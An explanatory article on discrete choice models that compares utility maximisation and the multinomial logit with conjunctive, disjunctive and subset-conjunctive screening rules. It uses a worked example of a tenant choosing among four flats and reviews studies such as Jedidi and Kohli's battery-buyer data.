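# Conjunctive, disjunctive and subset-conjunctive decision rules compared with utility maximisation in discrete choice

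## Trading attributes off and testing them one by one

A discrete choice is the choice of one option from a finite list, such as one flat to rent, one route to work, or one computer from a shop's range. Economists, psychologists, marketing researchers and transport planners who study such choices share most of their vocabulary. The options are called *alternatives*. Each alternative has *attributes* (rent, travel time), and each attribute takes a *level* (950 euros, 30 minutes). The *decision rule* is the procedure that turns those levels into a choice. In *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire list four things an analyst has to make assumptions about: who decides, which alternatives that person has, which attributes matter, and the decision rule.

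Most analysts assume that people maximise utility, meaning that they give every alternative an overall score and choose the alternative with the highest score. A short commute can then outweigh a high rent. Under other rules, a person sets a standard for each attribute and checks the attributes separately, without an overall score. The conjunctive rule requires an alternative to pass every test, so a flat can be rejected on rent alone, however good the rest of it is. The disjunctive rule requires it to pass at least one test, and the subset-conjunctive rule requires some number in between. A landlord can win over a tenant who weighs attributes by offering a larger flat at the same high rent, but only a lower rent will persuade a tenant with a fixed rent limit.

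### Adding up a utility

Consider a tenant who has to pick one of four flats.

| Flat | Rent (euros a month) | Commute (minutes) | Size (square metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 950 | 30 | 50 |
| Q | 1050 | 10 | 75 |
| R | 700 | 60 | 35 |
| S | 1200 | 45 | 45 |

Suppose the tenant's utility, with weights invented for the illustration, is

V = −0.01 × rent − 0.05 × commute + 0.1 × size.

For P, the rent contributes −9.5, the commute −1.5 and the size +5, for a total utility of −6.0. Each contribution is a *part-worth*, the utility that one level of one attribute adds to the alternative. The totals for Q, R and S are −3.5, −6.5 and −9.75, so a tenant who maximises this utility chooses Q.

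A utility of this kind is *additive*, because it is the sum of one term per attribute. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire point out that an attribute can be any function of the data, such as the logarithm of travel time or the ratio of cost to income, so an additive utility can still allow for a tenant who minds the first extra minutes of commuting more than later ones.

The scores have no natural unit, and adding ten to all four still leaves Q first. The trade-offs do have units, and they are what economists usually want from the exercise. One more minute of commuting lowers the tenant's utility by 0.05, and a rent cut of 5 euros raises it by 0.05. The tenant is therefore indifferent between the original flat and the same flat one minute further out and 5 euros cheaper. This exchange rate, 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 euros of rent per minute, is the *marginal rate of substitution*, or how much of one attribute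 a person would give up for a little more of another. When one of the two attributes is money, it is also a willingness to pay, which NYU Stern's lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2014) also give as a ratio of coefficients. By the same calculation, a square metre is worth 10 euros a month.

At these exchange rates, the tenant prefers Q to P. Q costs 100 euros more a month, but its commute is 20 minutes shorter, which is worth 100 euros to this tenant, and its 25 extra square metres are worth another 250. Q is therefore ahead by 250 euros a month, and the tenant would be indifferent between the two if Q's rent rose to 1300 euros.

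### The random utility model and the multinomial logit

An analyst observing the tenant sees rent, commute and size, but Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, following the economist Charles Manski, list four gaps in what the analyst knows. Some attributes go unrecorded, such as a noisy neighbour. Tastes differ between people in ways that age and income do not reveal. Measurements contain errors, as when a bus trip timetabled at 30 minutes takes 40. Analysts also use stand-ins for what they cannot measure, such as a postcode for the quality of a street.

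The *random utility model* puts all of this into one extra term. Person n's utility for alternative i is

U = V + ε,

where V is the part the analyst can compute and ε is the part the analyst cannot see and treats as random. The person still picks the alternative with the highest U. Since the analyst knows only V, the most the analyst can state is a probability for each alternative.

The psychologists L. L. Thurstone (1927) and R. Duncan Luce (1959) built early models of probabilistic choice. In the psychological interpretation, individual choice is itself random. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the economist Daniel McFadden instead treated the chooser as deterministic and attributed the uncertainty to the analyst. McFadden later explained in ACCESS Magazine that tastes vary across a population,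 and that the attributes of the alternatives determine the point in that distribution of tastes at which people switch from one alternative to another.

To get numbers out of the model the analyst has to assume a distribution for ε. The standard choice is the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability that ε falls below a value z is exp(−exp(−z)), with the ε of each alternative independent of the others. Suppose Q's unseen part happens to equal z. Q then beats P if P's unseen part is below z + V(Q) − V(P), and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that. Independence allows the analyst to multiply this probability by the matching ones for R and S. Averaging the product over every value that z can take leaves a formula with no integral in it:

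Pr(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(P)) + exp(V(Q)) + exp(V(R)) + exp(V(S))].

This is the *multinomial logit*, in which each option's choice probability is proportional to the exponential of its observed utility. For the four flats it gives Q 88.2 per cent, P 7.2 per cent, R 4.4 per cent and S 0.2 per cent. In practice the analyst starts from recorded choices and searches for the weights that make those choices most probable.

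The choice probabilities become more even as the unobserved part of utility, ε, varies more. The general formula multiplies every V by a scale parameter μ, which rises as the spread of ε falls. With μ at 1, as above, ε has a standard deviation of about 1.28, equivalent to 128 euros of monthly rent. Halving μ lowers Q's share to 64 per cent, and doubling it raises the share to 99 per cent. As μ grows without limit, the model becomes ordinary utility maximisation without randomness. Choice data alone cannot separate μ from the weights, so analysts fix μ, usually at 1.

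In the multinomial logit, the ratio of two alternatives' probabilities depends only on those two alternatives. This property, called *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, matters for any comparison with other decision rules, and it is often implausible. If a second flat identical to Q came on the market in the same building, the logit would cut P's share from 7.2 to 3.8 per cent, although one would expect the two identical flats to split Q's old share and leave P's roughly unchanged. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire illustrate the problem with two routes that overlap for almost their whole length. They also describe several extensions, such as the nested logit, that relax the restriction by allowing the unobserved parts of similar alternatives' utilities to be correlated.

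The other property, *regularity*, holds for random utility models in general. Adding an alternative never raises the probability of choosing one already there, because a flat that was not the best of three cannot be the best of four. If Q leaves the market, P's logit share rises from 7.2 to 61 per cent, and it falls back when Q returns. Cazor, Watling and colleagues (2024), in *A novel choice model combining utility maximization and the disjunctive decision rules*, list regularity among the testable properties of random utility models. Data that violate it are evidence against the whole class, whatever weights the analyst tries.

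### Testing against cutoffs

Instead of weights, the same tenant could have three limits: a rent of at most 1000 euros, a commute of at most 30 minutes, and at least 50 square metres. Each limit is a *cutoff*, the level an attribute must meet to count as acceptable.

| Flat | Rent at most 1000 | Commute at most 30 | Size at least 50 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
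| Q | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| R | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| S | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

Q, the clear favourite on utility, fails the rent test by 50 euros. Those 50 euros lowered its utility by 0.5, which a commute ten minutes shorter or five more square metres would offset. A tenant who insists on every test would reject Q even if it had 200 square metres and were next door to the office, and accepts only P. One who asks for any two passes accepts P and Q, and one who asks for a single pass accepts everything except S.

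A rule is *compensatory* if a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. It is *non-compensatory* if there are weaknesses that no strength elsewhere can make up for, or strengths that no weakness can undo. Q's rent is such a weakness under the strictest rule. R's rent of 700 euros is such a strength under the most lenient rule, because R would still be accepted if its commute grew from one hour to three. Cazor and colleagues describe the difference as one of procedure. Under a compensatory rule, people combine the attributes into one utility function and will trade some of one for some of another. Under a non-compensatory rule, they consider alternatives attribute by attribute and never form the total. Cutoffs are one way to do this. Another is a lexicographic rule, under which a person ranks the attributes by importance and takes the alternative that is best on the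 first, looking at the second only to break a tie. If rent comes first, the person chooses R.

The marginal rate of substitution is not useful for describing someone who chooses by cutoffs. Between 700 and 1000 euros, an extra euro of rent makes no difference to the tenant, who would need no compensation for it. Above 1000 euros, the tenant rejects the flat however much floor space it has. An analyst who fits a weighted sum to this person's choices may well still get a figure in euros per minute, but it would not describe a trade the person is willing to make.

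The names go back to the psychologist Clyde Coombs. *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2005) quotes his 1951 paper on behaviour for which the underlying attributes "do not compensate". In *conjunctive* behaviour "several attributes are required, each to a minimum degree", and in *disjunctive* behaviour the attributes combine on an either–or basis. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed something close to the conjunctive rule in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a critique of economic theory's assumption that people know and calculate everything. He borrowed from psychology the *aspiration level*, the point at which an outcome becomes satisfactory. For decisions with several goals and no common denominator, such as comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, Simon proposed a separate aspiration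 level for each goal and counted an outcome as satisfactory only if it reached all of them.

### What people consider and what they choose

The tenant who accepts P, Q and R still has to choose one of them. The alternatives left after screening form the *consideration set*. Simon's model already included such a set, the subset of available alternatives that a person "considers". Hauser (2014), in *Consideration-set heuristics*, describes how consumers often narrow the products down first and then choose among those that remain. A cutoff rule can therefore determine the whole decision, or it can narrow down the alternatives and leave the final choice to utility maximisation.

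Researchers work with two kinds of data. *Consideration data* record, for each alternative, whether a person would consider it. Jedidi and Kohli used consideration data from a battery manufacturer. In shopping malls, the manufacturer's interviewers showed 175 battery buyers 32 cards, each describing a possible battery by price, charge meter, environmental safety, rapid recharge, life and brand. The buyers said, one card at a time, whether they would consider buying the battery. *Choice data* record only which alternative a person took. Jedidi and Kohli also ran their analysis on data from a choice experiment about personal computers, and Cazor and colleagues used the routes that cyclists and public transport passengers in Greater Copenhagen had actually travelled.

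The two kinds support different conclusions. If the analyst learns only that the tenant chose P, the tenant may have ruled out Q because of its rent. The tenant may instead have an additive utility in which the part-worth of rent drops steeply above 1000 euros, which would also put P first. Or the weights may be exactly those given earlier and an unobserved factor led the tenant to choose P, which the logit model predicts for about seven tenants in a hundred. Cazor and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the random term can partly absorb non-compensatory behaviour in this way, as if it were only the analyst's ignorance of individual tastes.

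Consideration data provide more information about screening. If the tenant answers yes to P and no to the other three, the answers conflict with the weights given earlier, which rank Q well above P. Answers about more flats, with rents slightly above and below 1000 euros, would show whether there is a sharp limit and where it lies. But answering yes on a card does not commit anyone to anything. The battery buyers rejected only 18 per cent of the profiles on average, about six cards in 32, and people spending their own money might be stricter. The answers also do not show which of the accepted alternatives a person would buy.

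If we observe only people's choices, we have to infer their consideration sets. Jedidi and Kohli's choice model assigns a probability to every subset of the available alternatives that a person might have considered. Four flats have 15 non-empty subsets, and ten flats have 1023.

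## The conjunctive and disjunctive rules

Both rules start from yes-or-no judgements. For each of the m attributes, let x be 1 if the person finds the alternative's level acceptable and 0 if not. These *acceptability indicators* carry no information about how far an alternative clears a cutoff or falls short of it. Under the conjunctive rule, a person accepts an alternative if

x1 × x2 × … × xm = 1,

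because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Under the disjunctive rule, the condition is

x1 + x2 + … + xm ≥ 1.

Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, use indicators of this kind and trace the two rules to H. M. Johnson in 1935. Putting a larger number t on the right-hand side of the sum gives the subset-conjunctive rule.

With the tenant's three cutoffs, the products for flats P, Q, R and S are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the conjunctive rule keeps only P. The sums are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the disjunctive rule drops only S.

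The conjunctive rule can also be read as judging an alternative by its worst attribute, and the disjunctive rule as judging it by its best. The psychologist Robyn Dawes treated the selection of people this way in *Social Selection Based on Multidimensional Criteria* (1964). The same idea can be applied to the flats by expressing each level as the percentage by which it is better or worse than its cutoff.

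| Flat | Rent | Commute | Size | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Q | −5 | +67 | +50 | −5 | +67 |
| R | +30 | −100 | −30 | −100 | +30 |
| S | −20 | −50 | −10 | −50 | −10 |

A flat passes the conjunctive rule if its worst figure is at least zero, and the disjunctive rule if its best figure is. Only the sign counts, so the units don't affect which flats pass, and the attributes need no common scale. If the tenant then ranks the flats by their worst or best attribute, a common scale is needed, because the order can depend on the units. Ranked by worst attribute, the order is P, Q, S, R in percentages but P, R, Q, S in raw euros, minutes and square metres, because S is 200 euros over the rent limit and R is only 30 minutes over the commute limit.

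### Accepting under one rule is rejecting under the other

Suppose the tenant chooses which flats to discard instead of which to keep, and reverses each test, so the tests become rent above 1000 euros, commute over 30 minutes and size under 50 square metres. Q meets the rent condition, R meets two of the conditions and S meets all three. If meeting one condition is enough to discard a flat, the tenant discards Q, R and S, the same flats that fail the conjunctive rule. If a flat must meet all three to be discarded, the tenant discards only S and keeps the other three, as under the disjunctive rule. In symbols, the product of the x's is zero exactly when at least one of the values 1 − x is 1.

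Whether a person counts as conjunctive or disjunctive can therefore depend on what the researcher asked. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, analysed ratings by 29 clinicians who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. The clinicians gave extra weight to the scores on which a patient looked most disturbed, so Ganzach classed them as disjunctive. If they had rated the patients' health, the same habit would have made them conjunctive. Ganzach's convention is to scale every attribute so that a higher value goes with a higher judgement.

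The equivalence is logical, and it holds only if the cutoffs stay fixed. In *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009) report a comparison of web questionnaires in which people formed smaller consideration sets when they marked only the products they would consider than when they marked only the products they would reject. Keeping a product takes more work in the first format. The rules people used did not seem to change much, which suggests that products they were unsure about account for most of the difference.

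### How many alternatives survive

Suppose that a share p of the alternatives passes each test, and that the tests are independent. The share that passes all m tests is pᵐ. The share that passes at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, since (1 − p)ᵐ fail them all. The gap between the two shares widens quickly as attributes are added. The table gives both shares when half of the alternatives pass each test, and the pass rate each test would need for the person to keep one alternative in five.

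| Attributes | Conjunctive share kept, p = 50% | Disjunctive share kept, p = 50% | Pass rate to keep 20%, conjunctive | Pass rate to keep 20%, disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 58.5% | 7.2% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 85.1% | 2.2% |

A conjunctive rule over many attributes needs lax cutoffs, or it rejects almost every option, while a disjunctive rule needs strict cutoffs to reject any. A conjunctive rule that formally covers every attribute can therefore depend on only two or three in practice. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a car buyer whose minimum fuel economy is 5 miles per gallon, which every car meets. In a disjunctive rule, an attribute has no effect when no level of it is good enough for acceptance by itself.

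The share of options that people accept does not reveal which rule they used. The battery buyers in Jedidi and Kohli's data accepted 82 per cent of the cards, which described batteries by six attributes. If all the buyers used a conjunctive rule and the tests on the six attributes were equally strict, about 97 per cent of cards would have to pass each test. If they all used a disjunctive rule, 25 per cent would be enough. To tell the two rules apart, an analyst has to look at which cards the buyers turned down.

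Attributes in a real market are seldom independent. Hauser and colleagues note that cars with large engines tend to have good leg room and boot space, but also to be expensive and use a lot of fuel. When good levels go together, more alternatives pass every test, and fewer pass at least one, than if the attributes were independent. The opposite happens when good levels on one attribute come with poor levels on others, as when cheap flats are small and far out. Half of the four flats pass each test, so if the attributes were independent, 12.5 per cent would pass the conjunctive rule and 87.5 per cent the disjunctive. The actual shares are 25 and 75 per cent, because the two flats with a short commute are also the two large ones.

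The same arithmetic applies when it is the person who is uncertain. Kohli and Jedidi replace the zeros and ones with *acceptance probabilities*, the probability that a person finds a given level acceptable. If the tenant would accept a rent of 1050 euros with probability 0.3, and Q's commute and size with probability 0.9 each, then Q passes the conjunctive rule with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 24 per cent. Under the disjunctive rule the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 99 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the judgements are independent, which Kohli and Jedidi assume.

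### From survivors to a choice

Utility maximisation selects a single alternative unless there is a tie. The conjunctive and disjunctive rules sort alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable, which may leave several acceptable alternatives or none. For example, a tenant who uses the conjunctive rule and lowers the rent limit to 900 euros has no acceptable flat left.

Kohli and Jedidi write that such a person can either accept some levels that were unacceptable before or require fewer passes. Raising the tenant's rent limit back to 950 makes P acceptable, while allowing a commute of 60 minutes and a size of 35 square metres makes R acceptable instead. Requiring only two passes out of three makes both P and Q acceptable, and the tenant still has to choose between them.

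The disjunctive rule usually leaves a person with too many acceptable alternatives. Cazor and colleagues list three remedies: a more stringent criterion, a random choice among the survivors, or utility maximisation among them. For P, Q and R, a random choice gives each flat one chance in three, and maximising the utility from the previous section selects Q. With stricter cutoffs, the result depends on the limits chosen. Limits of 650 euros, 15 minutes and 60 square metres leave only Q, while limits of 700 euros, 5 minutes and 80 square metres leave only R.

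No set of disjunctive cutoffs accepts only P. R is cheaper, and Q is both nearer and larger, so at least one other flat meets any cutoff that P meets. A disjunctive rule can never single out an alternative that isn't the best on any attribute. A conjunctive rule can single out P with cutoffs at P's own levels, and it can do the same for any alternative that no other matches or beats on every attribute.

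A person can also reach a single alternative by taking the attributes in order, as in the lexicographic rule. Under *elimination by aspects*, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the person selects a desired feature (an aspect), eliminates every alternative that lacks it, and repeats this with another feature until one alternative remains. In Tversky's version the selection is random, but more important features are more likely to be selected. Hauser and colleagues note that many later researchers have assumed a fixed order. The order can decide the result. With the rent limit at 900 euros, a tenant who starts with rent is left with R alone, while one who starts with the commute is left with P and Q.

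Consideration data may not be enough to tell a lexicographic rule from a conjunctive one. To apply a lexicographic rule to consideration, an analyst has to specify where the person stops. Hauser and colleagues distinguish between stopping after a number of attributes and stopping after a number of alternatives. Suppose that rent is either low or high, the commute is either short or long, and rent matters more. A tenant who stops after two attributes considers the flats with a low rent and a short commute, just as a conjunctive tenant would. The analyst can tell the two apart only by also seeing how the tenant ranks the considered flats. Stopping after a number of alternatives can give a different result. If there is one flat of each kind, the lexicographic order is low and short, low and long, high and short, high and long. A tenant who stops after three flats considers every flat with a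 low rent or a short commute, and so would appear to be disjunctive.

### Criteria that depend on the menu

Whether a flat meets a fixed cutoff of 1000 euros doesn't depend on the other flats on offer. Cazor and colleagues allow other criteria too, such as being the best in the choice set on an attribute or not being much worse than a reference alternative. They illustrate the disjunctive rule with a fast, expensive trip (time 1, cost 2), a slow, cheap one (time 2, cost 1) and a compromise (1.2 on both). If the test on each attribute is "best in the set", the person accepts the first two trips but not the compromise, even though the compromise has the lowest total burden when time and cost are weighted equally (2.4, against 3 for each of the others).

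The "best in the set" criterion accepts R for its rent and Q for its commute and size. If Q is let to someone else, P becomes the nearest and largest flat and is then acceptable, even though P itself has not changed. With fixed cutoffs, removing Q could not make P acceptable.

A conjunctive version of the same test is nearly useless, because a flat would have to be the best on every attribute, and none of the four is. In the natural conjunctive counterpart, the tenant rejects any flat that is the worst on at least one attribute. This removes R, which has the longest commute and the smallest floor area, and S, which has the highest rent, leaving P and Q.

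Tests that depend on the menu can also break regularity. Suppose one of three flats is the cheapest, another the nearest and the third the largest. A tenant using a disjunctive rule accepts any flat that is best on at least one of these attributes and chooses at random among those accepted, so each flat has a probability of one third. If a fourth flat comes on the market that is cheaper and nearer than the other three but smaller than the largest, the tenant accepts only the new flat and the largest, and the probability of choosing the largest rises to one half. This cannot happen with fixed cutoffs and a random choice among accepted flats, because a new flat either fails and changes nothing or passes and lowers the probability of the others that pass.

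### Avoiding a weakness and finding a strength

A conjunctive rule suits decisions in which one bad attribute is enough to ruin the outcome. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, gives the example of pilot applicants, whose intelligence cannot make up for poor eyesight. Kohli and Jedidi mention employers screening job applicants and banks screening mortgage applications. A disjunctive rule suits a search for one outstanding talent, when the chooser can tolerate or work around the candidate's weaknesses. A football club that wants a player who is exceptional at either scoring or defending has little reason to average the two abilities.

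The two rules lead to different errors. Suppose an employer has three independent tests of suitability, and that suitable applicants pass each with probability 0.9 and unsuitable ones with probability 0.3. Under the conjunctive rule, 73 per cent of the suitable applicants and about 3 per cent of the unsuitable ones get through. Under the disjunctive rule, nearly all the suitable applicants get through, but so do 66 per cent of the unsuitable ones. An employer who fears a bad hire would prefer the conjunctive rule, while one who fears missing a good applicant and can try people out cheaply would prefer the disjunctive rule.

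Selectors disagree about which kind of decision they face. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, describes strategies that members of an admissions committee said they followed. One was to avoid any applicant with an area of weakness, because a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. Another was to look for signs of strength, the more the better, which differs from the disjunctive rule in that it counts the strengths. The first strategy would reject an applicant with very high marks on everything except one very low mark, while the second would admit them.

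### Einhorn's smooth versions

Psychologists in the 1960s commonly studied judgement by regressing a person's ratings on the information that the person had received, and a rule made of yes-or-no tests does not fit easily into a regression. In *Use of Nonlinear, Noncompensatory Models in Decision Making* (1970), Hillel Einhorn replaced the two rules with smooth functions that approximate them. With Y the overall judgement and X1 to Xm the attribute values, the conjunctive approximation is

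Y = X1^b1 × X2^b2 × … × Xm^bm,

up to a constant, and the disjunctive one is

Y = 1 / [(a1 − X1)^b1 × (a2 − X2)^b2 × … × (am − Xm)^bm],

where each a is a constant a little above the highest value that its attribute can take. Taking logarithms turns both into weighted sums, which ordinary regression can estimate.

Two jobs rated from 1 to 10 on pay and on interest show how the rules differ. One job scores 9 and 1 and the other 5 and 5, so their averages are equal. With both b's at one half, the conjunctive formula favours the even job, giving it 5 and the uneven job 3. With both a's at 11, the disjunctive formula favours the uneven job, giving it 0.22 and the even job 0.17.

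Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, objected that the multiplicative formula is compensatory and should not be confused with the conjunctive rule as Coombs defined it. A job that scores 3 and 10 gets 5.5 and beats the even job, so its strength makes up for its weakness. The objection is correct, because taking logarithms turns the formula into an additive utility over the logarithms of the attributes. It penalises low values heavily but sets no cutoff.

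The tests gave mixed results. Einhorn reported in 1970 that the nonlinear functions fitted some decision data better than the linear model. In a 1971 study, he had people rank hypothetical jobs on attributes such as income and the chance to pursue special interests. Birnbaum reports that the multiplicative model correlated better than the linear one with the rankings of 32 of the 37 participants. For graduate admissions, according to Ogilvie, the two models did equally well. Also in 1971, Lewis Goldberg compared the models on the judgments of 29 clinicians who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, and the linear model did better for every clinician. Ogilvie adds that the disjunctive formula did poorly in every one of these comparisons that included it.

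Birnbaum's more damaging criticism was that all these comparisons used correlation, which can be higher for the wrong model. He demonstrated this with error-free data. When the ratings were perfectly additive, the multiplicative model had a correlation of 0.998 and the linear model 0.933. When the ratings were perfectly multiplicative, the linear model had the higher correlation, 0.930 to 0.899. This can happen because both regressions use the attribute values as given, without allowing for how people value them. In the additive example, each doubling of an attribute added the same amount to the rating, as may well be true of income. Someone who adds up the merits of a job and values income this way could therefore have looked conjunctive in Einhorn's study.

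Einhorn had also suggested that people use the conjunctive strategy when accepting a bad alternative is costly. Ogilvie tested this by asking people to rate 40 job applicants from six numerical scores. The linear model generally fitted better, and the conjunctive model at best matched it. In the first experiment, this happened when the instructions stressed the cost of mistakes. In the second, it happened when the cost was low and the scores had labels such as "experience". The second result is the opposite of what Einhorn's hypothesis implies.

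Ganzach instead added a term for *scatter*, the spread of a patient's scores around that patient's own average, to the linear model of the clinicians' ratings. If two patients have the same average, a disjunctive judge rates the one with more scatter higher, and a conjunctive judge rates that patient lower. The scatter term was significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians and positive on average, which is consistent with a disjunctive rule, though Einhorn's disjunctive formula had fitted the same clinicians badly. The term added only about one percentage point of explained variance in models that explained 58 per cent on average. Ganzach acknowledges that curved subjective scales could produce the same pattern, which is Birnbaum's problem again, but prefers the disjunctive explanation because it is simpler.

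## The subset-conjunctive rule

A person who can live with a flaw, but wants more than one good point, needs a rule between the conjunctive and the disjunctive. Jedidi and Kohli and Kohli and Jedidi, two 2005 articles by the same pair of marketing researchers, introduced the *subset-conjunctive rule* for this purpose. A person accepts an alternative if it is acceptable on at least t of its m attributes:

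x1 + x2 + … + xm ≥ t.

Setting t to 1 gives the disjunctive rule, and setting it to m gives the conjunctive rule. Each person has one value of t, which can differ between people. Of the four flats, a tenant with t = 2 accepts P and Q. Dzyabura (2012), in *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies*, points out that researchers on organisations use a mathematically equivalent rule derived from "image theory".

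Over many attributes, a conjunctive rule rejects almost every alternative and a disjunctive rule rejects almost none. Intermediate values of t help avoid both extremes. The table assumes six independent attributes, with half of the alternatives passing each test.

| Passes required | Share of alternatives kept | Failures that rule an alternative out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (disjunctive) | 98.4% | 6 |
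| 2 | 89.1% | 5 |
| 3 | 65.6% | 4 |
| 4 | 34.4% | 3 |
| 5 | 10.9% | 2 |
| 6 (conjunctive) | 1.6% | 1 |

Changing t by one greatly changes the number of alternatives kept, so someone who wants to keep about half of them has to move a cutoff as well.

### Any two attributes, or two particular ones

A tenant who requires any two passes out of three follows a different rule from one who requires passes on rent and commute and ignores size. The second tenant uses a conjunctive rule over two chosen attributes and accepts only P, because Q fails on rent. The first accepts any alternative that passes on rent and commute, rent and size, or commute and size. With six attributes and t = 3, there are 20 combinations of three attributes, and an alternative must pass on every attribute in at least one of them.

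Jedidi and Kohli treat the rule over particular attributes as a special case of the subset-conjunctive rule. If the tenant ignores size, the analyst can record every size as a failure and set t to 2, or record every size as a pass and set t to 3. Both versions accept the same flats. An analyst who estimates both t and the pass-or-fail judgements from data therefore cannot interpret t on its own.

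The rule can also give a decision when some information is missing. Suppose an advertisement gives a flat's rent and commute but not its size. A tenant who requires any two of these three attributes to be acceptable can accept the flat if both known attributes are acceptable and reject it if both are unacceptable, whatever its size. If only one is acceptable, the decision depends on the size. Jedidi and Kohli assume that the person then rejects the alternative, which treats the missing attribute as unacceptable, but a tenant could instead ask the landlord for the size. A tenant using a conjunctive rule, who requires all three attributes to be acceptable, could reject the flat on an incomplete advertisement but could not accept it.

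### The probability of at least t passes

Jedidi and Kohli give two reasons the acceptance probability of an attribute level might lie between 0 and 1. A person's taste may be unsettled, as when someone cannot decide between a Japanese and an Indian restaurant. Or the person may know too little, like a television buyer who gets conflicting advice from experts. Because each level has its own probability, the levels don't need an order. A buyer can accept brands A and C and reject B, which no single cutoff can express.

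In a random utility model the uncertainty is one random term added to the alternative's total. Here it enters separately at each attribute, so the analyst has to work out how likely the alternative is to collect t passes. Kohli and Jedidi do this by taking the attributes in any order, one at a time. Let A(s, k) be the probability that at least s of the attributes from number k to number m are acceptable. Attribute k is acceptable with probability p, and then the attributes after it have to supply only s − 1 passes. Otherwise they have to supply all s. Therefore

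A(s, k) = p × A(s − 1, k + 1) + (1 − p) × A(s, k + 1).

The calculation stops when no more passes are needed, which gives a probability of 1, or when fewer attributes remain than the passes needed, which gives 0.

Take a flat whose rent, commute and size are acceptable to a tenant with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With t = 2, there are two cases:

- The rent is acceptable (0.9). The tenant then needs at least one pass from commute and size, which has probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72.
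- The rent is unacceptable (0.1). The tenant then needs both of the others, which has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The total probability of acceptance is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.666. The disjunctive rule (t = 1) gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.972, and the conjunctive rule (t = 3) gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162. The same tastes can lead to near-certain acceptance or probable rejection, depending on t.

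Multiplying the probabilities again assumes that the judgements are independent. If a tenant who judges the rent leniently tends to judge the commute leniently too, both will pass together more often than the formula implies.

### Estimating t from yes-or-no answers

An analyst sees only which alternatives a person accepted. Given t and the probability that each attribute level is acceptable, the recursion gives the probability that the person accepts each alternative. The likelihood of the person's answers is the product of the acceptance probabilities of the accepted alternatives and the rejection probabilities of the rejected ones. Jedidi and Kohli find the level probabilities that maximise this likelihood for every t from 1 to m, and keep the t with the highest maximum. If an attribute has an obvious order, such as price, they require a better level to be at least as acceptable as a worse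 one.

People differ, so Jedidi and Kohli use a latent class model, which assumes a number of unobserved customer segments with separate acceptance probabilities. A person's likelihood is the average of the likelihoods under each segment, weighted by segment size. Once the model is fitted, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person belongs to each segment. Adding segments always improves the fit, so Jedidi and Kohli choose the combination of t and number of segments with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each estimated parameter to a measure of poor fit. All the segments in a fitted model share the same t.

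To test the procedure, they generated artificial answers from the rule itself in 20 conditions that varied the true t, the sample size and the amount of error, with 100 data sets per condition. The procedure picked the true t in 93.2 per cent of the trials, and the estimated parameters were off by 0.04 on average. Kohli and Jedidi ran separate simulations with five attributes and a true t of 3, and recovered it in 96.9 per cent of the runs. They recovered it in every run when the acceptance probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and in 92.5 per cent when the probabilities were less extreme and the samples smaller.

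These results show that the procedure can find the right t if people use a subset-conjunctive rule, but not whether people use one. Another of Kohli and Jedidi's simulations is less encouraging on that question. They fitted a logistic regression, the standard additive model for yes-or-no answers, to data generated by the subset-conjunctive rule. Its log-likelihood was on average only about 1 per cent worse than that of the correct model, and the gap shrank as the uncertainty in the answers grew.

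Kohli and Jedidi's cancer diagnosis example shows two models that fit about equally well but still disagree. The data describe cells from 569 patients with a breast lump, of whom 212 had a malignant tumour. Kohli and Jedidi tested whether having at least t of seven abnormal characteristics could identify the malignant cases. The rule fitted best at t = 2, with a log-likelihood of −84.4, against −96.0 for the disjunctive rule and −134.1 for the conjunctive rule (values closer to zero mean a better fit). A logistic regression reached −83.8, and both it and the subset-conjunctive model classified 94.2 per cent of the tumours correctly.

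For a cell sample with low values on the worst radius and the worst number of concave points, and high values on the other five characteristics, the logistic regression gives a 0.2 per cent probability of malignancy, because the two low values reduce it sharply. The subset-conjunctive estimates give about 54 per cent by the recursion. Kohli and Jedidi put it above 61 per cent, but they add two probabilities that the recursion would combine. No patient in the data had such a sample, so the data cannot show which model is right. Kohli and Jedidi conclude only that the data are consistent with the rule.

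### The battery buyers

The main test on real consumers is Jedidi and Kohli's study of the 175 battery buyers and their 32 cards. The price on a card was the current price, 25 per cent higher or 50 per cent higher, and battery life was standard or 50 per cent longer. Brand had no significant effect in any model, which left five attributes.

Treating all the buyers as one group, Jedidi and Kohli obtained the following log-likelihoods.

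| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| t = 1 (disjunctive) | −2011 |
| t = 2 | −1999 |
| t = 3 | −2023 |
| t = 4 | −2078 |
| t = 5 (conjunctive) | −2215 |
| Logistic regression | −2004 |

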